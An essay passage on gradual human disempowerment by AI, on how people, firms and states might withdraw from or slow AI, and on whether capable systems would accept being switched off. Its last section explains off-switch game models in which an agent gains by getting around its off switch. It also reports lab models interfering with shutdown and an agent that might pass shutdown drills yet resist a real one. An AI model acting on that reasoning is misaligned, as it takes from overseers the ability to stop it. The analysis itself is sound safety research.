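This could happen even if every AI system did what its owner wanted, because each system obeys its own owner and nobody instructs the economy as a whole. For example, one company's agents might buy land for a data centre, another's might buy up electricity, and a third's might persuade the council to approve both. Rents in the town could double even though every agent followed orders. The owners may regret that, just as the two firms that dismissed their reviewers under competitive pressure both ended up worse off.

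Obedience also helps people only if the AI systems they command can protect their interests. Someone with no income and no shares may have a perfectly obedient assistant on her phone, but it can't give her the money to outbid a data centre company for her flat.

Obedient AI is useful, because people would lose control faster if systems ignored their owners. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if researchers solved that problem completely, people could still lose influence as institutions stopped needing them.

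### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. He examines *Gradual Disempowerment* and a related account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and finds that the feedback in both only makes things worse. Neither models the feedback that slows a trend down, such as a public that notices what is happening and fights it. He identifies several missing mechanisms:

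- **Interpretation.** People act on what they believe is happening. If customers think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. If people expect AI to take their power, they may act early enough to prove the forecast wrong.
- **Mobilisation.** Beliefs can turn into organised movements, which provoke opposing ones. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the industry, against radicals who have lost theirs.
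- **Path dependence.** Early choices can last. Britain settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks by law in 1846. A rule today that an official must decide every refusal of benefits might survive in the same way.
- **Different regimes.** The European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions, so AI is unlikely to spread through all of them in the same way.
- **Attachment and reactance.** Some people bond with AI systems and defend them, as GPT-4o's users did. Others resist because they feel that something is taking away their freedom, a response psychologists call reactance.

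Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which reactions to AI's expected arrival become strong enough to redirect AI. That could happen while AI is still far from superhuman.

This is a good criticism of any forecast of a smooth decline. People have begun to react, as California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows. But not all of his mechanisms favour human influence. The loyalists might win, and he accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. He also accepts that the gradual scenario could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it. So he gives reasons to expect conflict, but not to expect that people would still have their influence afterwards.

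*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that protest might stop working because of surveillance and automated security forces. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that countries that limit AI to protect their citizens could fall behind, leaving the most powerful economies in the states where people have the least say. They don't regard this outcome as inevitable, because they say people can still intervene.

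Past resistance suggests that timing matters. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, faced thousands of troops and lost. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. Both groups were angry and organised, but the studios still needed writers to make their programmes. If that is why the writers won, Jedlička's mechanisms give people the best chance of keeping influence while companies still need their work. Votes might remain effective for longer, but only if elected governments can still act on them.

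### Owners, pensioners and children

Many people already have money and influence without working. Some shareholders live on dividends, and politicians court pensioners because they vote. States also spend heavily on children, who can't vote or earn. If the law can protect these groups, it could protect everyone.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks influence comes only from work. But each of these groups relies on other people. Workers have a reason to defend pensions because they expect to need one, and children have parents who vote, and will later pay taxes themselves. If nearly everyone were without work and the government didn't need them, it isn't clear who would defend their claims, though they would at least be a large majority of voters.

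Alaska is a small test case. Since 1982 the state has paid almost every resident an equal yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. When oil revenue fell in 2016, the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled that residents had no automatic right to the full amount, contrary to what they had believed. In 2018 voters elected a governor who promised full dividends. Residents still receive a valuable payment, but the legislature has usually paid less than the full amount.

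People who own shares can lose influence even if nobody takes anything from them, though ownership looks safer because shares rise in value with the economy. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who notes that England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Suppose human shareholders and AI-run companies each start with half of a country's wealth and earn 20% a year on it. The shareholders spend a quarter of their earnings, while the AI-run companies reinvest everything. After 20 years the shareholders are 16 times as rich, but their share of the wealth has fallen from 50% to about 30%.

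Many people would accept that bargain, and shareholders who saved more could slow the decline. The bigger problem is that most people own very little. Spreading ownership would help them most if it happened before their wages fell, while they still had the leverage to demand it.

### A loyal adviser for everyone

AI could also give citizens more influence. If a council publishes a 900-page housing plan, a tenant has no time to read it, but a loyal AI adviser could find the two pages that affect her street, draft an objection and put her in touch with 300 neighbours who have the same complaint. Unlike large companies, most citizens have never been able to afford this kind of help.

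Kulveit and colleagues' proposals include such advisers, called "AI delegates", which would represent people faithfully and keep up with an automated economy. But an adviser can only help its user use the power they already have. The tenant's objection counts because the council has to consider it or because her neighbours vote. A better-written objection wouldn't help if neither were true, and the developer would have advisers too.

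It is harder to say whether people solve shared problems more easily when they all have clever advisers. An adviser would tell each of the two competing firms to dismiss its reviewer, but it might also tell both to support a law that stopped them. By making negotiation easier, advisers should make such agreements more common. But they could also become better at finding loopholes and bluffing, so that nobody would dare to sign. No experiment has settled this at close to the scale of a country.

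Even an AI adviser that seems loyal may influence what its user wants. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with others who use AI before they compete with independent AI systems. If people who use AI produce better work that reflects their values less faithfully, important work could move away from what people care about even while it is still credited to a person.

### What anyone can measure so far

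Labour's share of income is the most obvious measure of how much the economy needs people. Kulveit and colleagues say the American share has stayed around 60% for over a century. A narrower official measure, covering only businesses outside farming, fell to 53.8% by the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. But much of that fall happened between 2000 and the early 2010s, before companies had today's AI, and economists also blame globalisation and the growth of very large firms.

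Labour's share can also stay the same while people lose influence. The purchasing manager might keep her salary, for example, while the agents make all her decisions.

Drago and Laine suggest looking at where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country, while oil supplied about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If the first figure rose towards the others, they would take it as a sign that the curse had begun. This measure is a useful warning, but it could miss AI profits that companies move to low-tax countries or pay out to shareholders, who are then taxed as individuals. A high figure also wouldn't prove that citizens had lost power, as Norway shows.

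The available counts of AI's part in public decisions are cruder. American federal agencies outside defence and intelligence listed more than 1,700 uses of AI for 2024, over twice as many as the year before, and said that 227 of them could affect people's rights or safety. A program that sorts emails counts the same as one that helps decide who gets a benefit. The list also doesn't record how often officials follow AI's advice, and it can't include informal use. In August 2025, for example, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion.

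Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures, such as the share of major company decisions that AI mostly makes and how much AI systems spend without supervision. They also suggest tracking the complexity of laws as a rough guide to whether people can still understand them, though some laws were incomprehensible long before legislators had AI.

None of these figures shows that people have lost much influence to AI so far, but they can't rule it out either. This is because most of them measure how much people earn or how much AI does, not whether people get their way when they want something different. Researchers could study influence more directly by following disputes. For example, if a city elected a mayor who had promised to return decisions on benefit claims from AI to officials, researchers could record whether the officials got the work back, how long it took and who tried to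 prevent it.

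## Who could withdraw from AI, and what withdrawal would achieve

A city that took benefit decisions back from AI would have withdrawn only from its own system. Its residents would still deal with banks, landlords and employers that use AI. Similarly, AI systems that others keep using can still affect anyone who withdraws, even if they stay away.

### A person

Most people can stop using AI today, but it is much harder to stop others from using it on them. Suppose the purchasing manager deletes her chatbot and goes back to writing her own letters. She regains control of what they say and probably keeps her skill at writing them. But software may still rank her job applications, and her bank may still use AI to decide on her mortgage.

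It is also hard to withdraw from AI alone. If a worker doesn't use AI but her colleagues plan their work through an AI assistant, she has to ask them what they agreed. The Amish, a Christian group of about 400,000 people in North America, avoid much of this difficulty by deciding together which technologies to use.

The Amish accept some technologies and refuse others. Each church district, usually a few dozen families, has its own rules, which members reaffirm twice a year. When a new device appears, the district considers how it would affect the community. Many districts forbid members to own cars but let them hire a driver, because they expect car ownership, unlike occasional rides, to scatter families. Many keep telephones out of the house but allow one in a shed that several families share. A district that judged AI this way might accept a program that reads letters aloud but refuse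 one that writes them.

This practice has lasted for more than a century, and most Amish children join the church as adults. A farmer who works his fields without a tractor doesn't lose out to his Amish neighbours, because they don't use one in theirs either, and they help him with the harvest. The church can also shun baptised members who break its rules.

The Amish are still exposed to the technologies they refuse. Cars hit their buggies. In the 1960s, dairies began to insist on refrigerated milk tanks. Amish farmers in Pennsylvania wouldn't use mains electricity, so they kept their customers by cooling the tanks with diesel engines. The Amish also depend on the tolerance of a much larger society, which has exempted them from some of its laws on schooling and social security. Their unusual control over how they live barely extends to the country around them, so if AI companies pushed up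 the price of farmland, Amish families would have to pay it.

### A firm

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because of a new voice bot. The staff's union objected that calls were rising, and in August the bank admitted its mistake and let the staff stay. It could reverse the decision quickly because they had not yet left. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, took longer to change course. In 2024 it said its AI assistant did the work of 700 people, but a year later it began recruiting people again because the quality of its service had suffered.

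Both companies withdrew only partly, and Klarna kept its assistant. Customers quickly notice bad service, which gives a firm a reason to step back from AI. The steel manufacturer has less reason to do so, and it also faces the competition and the cost of stopping described in earlier sections.

If the manufacturer went back to human buyers, those buyers would still negotiate with the mills' agents. The firm would regain control of its own orders, but not of a market in which prices changed every minute. A new owner could also replace the buyers with agents again. A contract with employees can make a withdrawal more durable, as long as the firm still needs them.

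### A state

In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country. To get the ban lifted, OpenAI gave users more information and more control over their data, and the service returned about four weeks after it was blocked. Some people got around the ban in the meantime. In an early analysis, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools to bypass internet blocks.

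People who think a state can give up a powerful technology for a long time often cite Japan. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, and within decades Japanese armies were using them in large numbers. Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that Japan then chose to return to the sword for more than two centuries under the Tokugawa shoguns, its military rulers from 1603.

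Historians have doubted much of this story. The shoguns restricted gunmaking but didn't abolish it, and regional lords kept their arsenals. The historian David Howell describes how farmers kept guns to protect their crops from wild boar and deer. Soldiers had little use for guns mainly because Japan had almost no wars after 1638. This looks more like gun control in a peaceful country than the abandonment of a technology. The restrictions also depended on keeping stronger powers away. When American warships arrived in 1853, the shogunate couldn't resist their demands, and Japan rearmed in a hurry.

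Biological weapons are a better example, because the United States did give them up. President Nixon ended the programme in 1969 without waiting for other countries, and a 1972 treaty banned such weapons worldwide. Joy calls the American decision "a shining example of relinquishment". He explains that the weapons would have taken enormous effort to create, but that hostile states or terrorists could then have copied them easily. The United States also gave up little, since it had nuclear weapons and its military doubted that germs would be reliable in battle.

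The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992. The treaty had no inspection system that might have exposed the programme.

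Americans thus spent about two decades exposed to weapons that their government had given up. That doesn't make the decision a mistake, because American anthrax wouldn't have protected anyone from Soviet anthrax, and another large programme would have created more chances for leaks and theft. But AI that finds weaknesses in software can also help repair them, so a state that gave it up might weaken its own defences.

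Germany's exit from nuclear power shows that a state can also give up a technology it relies on heavily. Reactors supplied more than a fifth of the country's electricity in 2010. That year the government extended their working lives, but it reversed that decision after the Fukushima disaster in Japan in March 2011. The last three reactors closed 12 years later, in April 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha found that coal plants and imports replaced much of the lost nuclear power in the early years, and that the greatest harm was additional deaths from air pollution. Germans are still exposed to nuclear accidents because France runs reactors near the border.

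### What made giving up easier

Germany could replace its reactors with other power stations, and the United States could rely on other weapons. Neither country gave a rival a decisive advantage by withdrawing. France, for example, kept its reactors but didn't overpower Germany as a result. Japan's restraint, however, ended when countries with much better weapons arrived. The Amish can ignore military rivals because the United States defends them.

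Enforcement was also fairly easy in the cases that lasted. The people in a church district know each other, and it is easy to tell whether a reactor is running. The Soviet programme was much harder to detect because the same equipment can produce vaccines and biological weapons.

General-purpose AI would be hard to give up by these standards. It is useful almost everywhere, rivals who kept it could gain a lot, and anyone who has copied an openly released model can run it in private. Inspectors could find the large data centres that train the most capable models, but they would also have to know what the computers were doing. Some uses would be easier to give up. A state that kept AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons would lose very little if its officers already made those decisions well, though other states would find it hard to check that it had done so.

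### The whole world

If every country withdrew at once, none would be exposed to another's systems, but each would have to trust the others not to cheat. The United States proposed something similar for nuclear weapons in 1946. Its Baruch Plan would have put the dangerous work under an international agency, but the United Nations never adopted it. Joy blames American politics and distrust for the failure of such efforts. Earlier, the scientists building the first atomic bomb had started because they feared a German one, but they carried on after Germany was defeated. Joy thinks they continued mainly because the project had gained momentum.

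In 2000, Joy wanted the world to give up the dangerous parts of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things at the scale of molecules). This would have stopped research as well as products. He thought it was the only realistic choice, because these technologies could copy themselves and small groups would be able to build them. He expected defences to come too late and thought they might be just as dangerous.

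Relinquishment would have required inspections of companies and computer networks on an unprecedented scale. Companies would have lost some trade secrets, and everyone some privacy. Joy also relied on scientists to refuse dangerous work and to report colleagues who did it. He considered this difficult but possible. In the 26 years since, no government has adopted relinquishment as a general policy. It would mean giving up a great deal, since Joy himself expected genetic engineering to produce new treatments and perhaps cures.

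Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, would stop much less. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he proposes forbidding systems that are autonomous, general and highly capable all at once, at or above human level, partly by capping the computing power that goes into them. The ban would not cover AlphaGo, for example, which is highly capable but only plays Go. He calls the systems outside the ban "Tool AI". His term covers more than Karnofsky's, because his tools may act by themselves if their makers can guarantee limits on what they do. A guarantee, for him, is a numerical estimate of how likely a failure is, with a good reason to believe it. He hopes that mathematicians and AI will eventually prove that a system's off switch works.

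Aguirre concedes that waiting would delay cures for diseases. He still thinks it is better, because people could build more powerful AI once they knew how to do it safely, and almost everyone would still benefit, whereas a disaster might leave no second chance. This is a strong argument, but "almost everyone" leaves out the people who would die in the meantime. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease only a few years before there was a cure.

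In practice, competition pushes developers to turn tools into agents, so governments would have to keep enforcing any line they drew between the two. Aguirre's answer to whether people could manage Tool AI is a "clear...maybe".

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and the public supports it. More than 50,000 people signed it within weeks, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. In November 2026, US Representative Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, but Congress has passed neither measure.

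### Slowing down instead of stopping

Many people at AI companies want to slow AI down, or at least to be able to. In July 2026, 1,134 of them signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number later passed 1,200. The signatories say that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of the most advanced AI, and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Granting this request would not slow AI by itself. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted to prepare for a slowdown but didn't ask for one yet.

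Two months later, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did ask for one. He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
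3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

This would not halt training. Amodei thinks that even one or two extra years before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. OpenAI also promised to adopt the first step, but its later agreements with evaluators gave them less than full employee access. Anthropic and OpenAI have each paused some work on their own, but the companies have not announced a shared limit on how fast they improve their models. In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for legislation.

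Some critics think the plan leaves too much to the companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives are dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's own race towards superintelligence encourages rivals to race. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but doubted that research would slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He suggested that companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers, but not the risk of losing control of a model inside a laboratory.

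Governments have objected for almost the opposite reason. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China and protect American dominance. The complaint has some basis, because Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and says that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. His reasoning is consistent, since a country that slowed down alone could find itself in Japan's position in 1853. But China has little reason to join a plan designed to keep it behind.

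The two governments nevertheless agreed in September to hold a dialogue on what the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", its name for AI. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue would include a direct channel for the two countries to warn each other about serious incidents, and that he expected them to share methods for testing models before release. None of this stops AI development, but a warning channel could prevent one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack.

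Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, went slightly further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a person involved. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Bessent also said the agreement wouldn't affect competition between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

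States might keep a narrow limit like this, because each has its own reasons to fear a war that no person chose to start. But "involved" could mean anything from careful judgment to pressing a button after twenty seconds. Kitsch Liao, a China analyst at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that unless governments specify which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure may come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

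### Whether a capable system would let people stop it

All of these plans rely on AI systems stopping when people decide they should. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish stopping one component from stopping the process it belongs to, which may continue even if the component obeys. If the manager switches off a purchasing agent that has already sent out next year's steel forecast, the mills' agents may keep planning production around that forecast. Backup copies that keep a service going when one copy fails can also keep a harmful process going.

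A system might also have a reason not to obey. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a simple model. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it isn't certain what that is.

Suppose a purchasing agent is considering a contract that has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the manager and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it signs without asking, the average result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it waits and the manager always judges correctly, she approves a good contract and blocks a bad one for a result of 0, so the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The agent does better by leaving her the off switch, because it learns from her decision whether the contract is good.

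Now suppose she judges wrongly with probability *e*, whether the contract is good or bad. The average result of waiting is:

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

Waiting beats acting only if 6 − 10*e* is greater than 2, so *e* must be below 0.4. In other words, she has to be wrong less often than the agent would be if it signed everything. As the agent gets better at choosing contracts, this becomes a harder standard to meet:

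| Chance that the contract is good | Agent acts at once | Agent waits for a perfect judge | Agent waits for a judge who is wrong 20% of the time | Waiting pays if she is wrong less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 7 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 7.9 | 1% |

The manager is equally good in every row, but the agent gains by asking her only in the first row. A wider capability gap can therefore give even a well-meaning system a reason to get around its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the child switch it off. An adult dealing with a superhuman AI could be in the same position as the toddler.

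Unequal stakes can restore the reason to wait, just as they can justify overruling an agent that judges better. Real people may also make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume in their model of human error.

Designers could make the agent less sure of itself, so that it asks more often. But if it is much less certain than the evidence justifies, it also becomes less useful, and the loss grows when it has more options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the agent could find out what it needs to know without her, it might have a reason to disable the switch, gather the information and decide for itself. And if it had a goal of its own, such as keeping the factory supplied no matter what, it would generally have a reason to disable the switch whenever she might use it.

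The original game assumes that the person knows everything that the AI does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In their example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, while the AI knows only which version the deletion program was written for. The results of running the program are:

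| Her computer | Program for the old version | Program for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | +5 |

All four cases are equally likely, and not running the program is worth 0. If the AI always asks but can't tell her which program it has, her best policy is to allow the program only on a new computer, which gives an average result of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI asks only about the new program and runs the old one without asking, which at worst does a small amount of harm. So even when a perfectly rational person and an AI want the same thing, the AI can do better by sometimes not asking her.

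More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that an AI in this game never needs to defer to a person if it knows everything she knows. That gives the manager a reason to keep her own sources at the mills. But they also found cases where giving the person more information makes the AI defer less, so this isn't a complete solution.

These calculations don't settle what a real system would do, because developers can train AI to follow a rule of accepting shutdown, just as a good employee leaves the building when the fire alarm rings without first estimating the chance of a fire. *The Veto Variable* (2026) attributes a version of this argument to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Training that rewards deference and penalises attempts to avoid shutdown may produce systems that remain willing to be corrected.

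A rule like this would sometimes make results worse. In the 90% row of the table, the agent loses one point on average by waiting for the manager. But the agent may overestimate its own ability. If it estimates that 90% of its contracts are good when only 60% are, it gains two points on average by waiting. With these numbers, the rule improves the average result if the chance of this overconfidence is more than one in three. People who can't check an AI's confidence therefore have a good reason to want the rule, even if it usually makes their results somewhat worse.

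In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Aran Nayebi gives the rule a mathematical form. His agent has separate scores for deferring to people and for doing its task, and it always compares the deference scores first, so no gain on the task can make up for disabling the off switch. Its deference doesn't depend on being uncertain about what people want, so it would keep deferring as it became more capable.

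The proof applies to an agent that really has those priorities, and developers would still have to produce one by training. In laboratory tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so current training doesn't reliably produce such an agent. The manufacturer could test its own agents by stopping them on ordinary days, in the middle of deals they were about to win. But an agent that could recognize these drills might pass every one and still resist a real shutdown.
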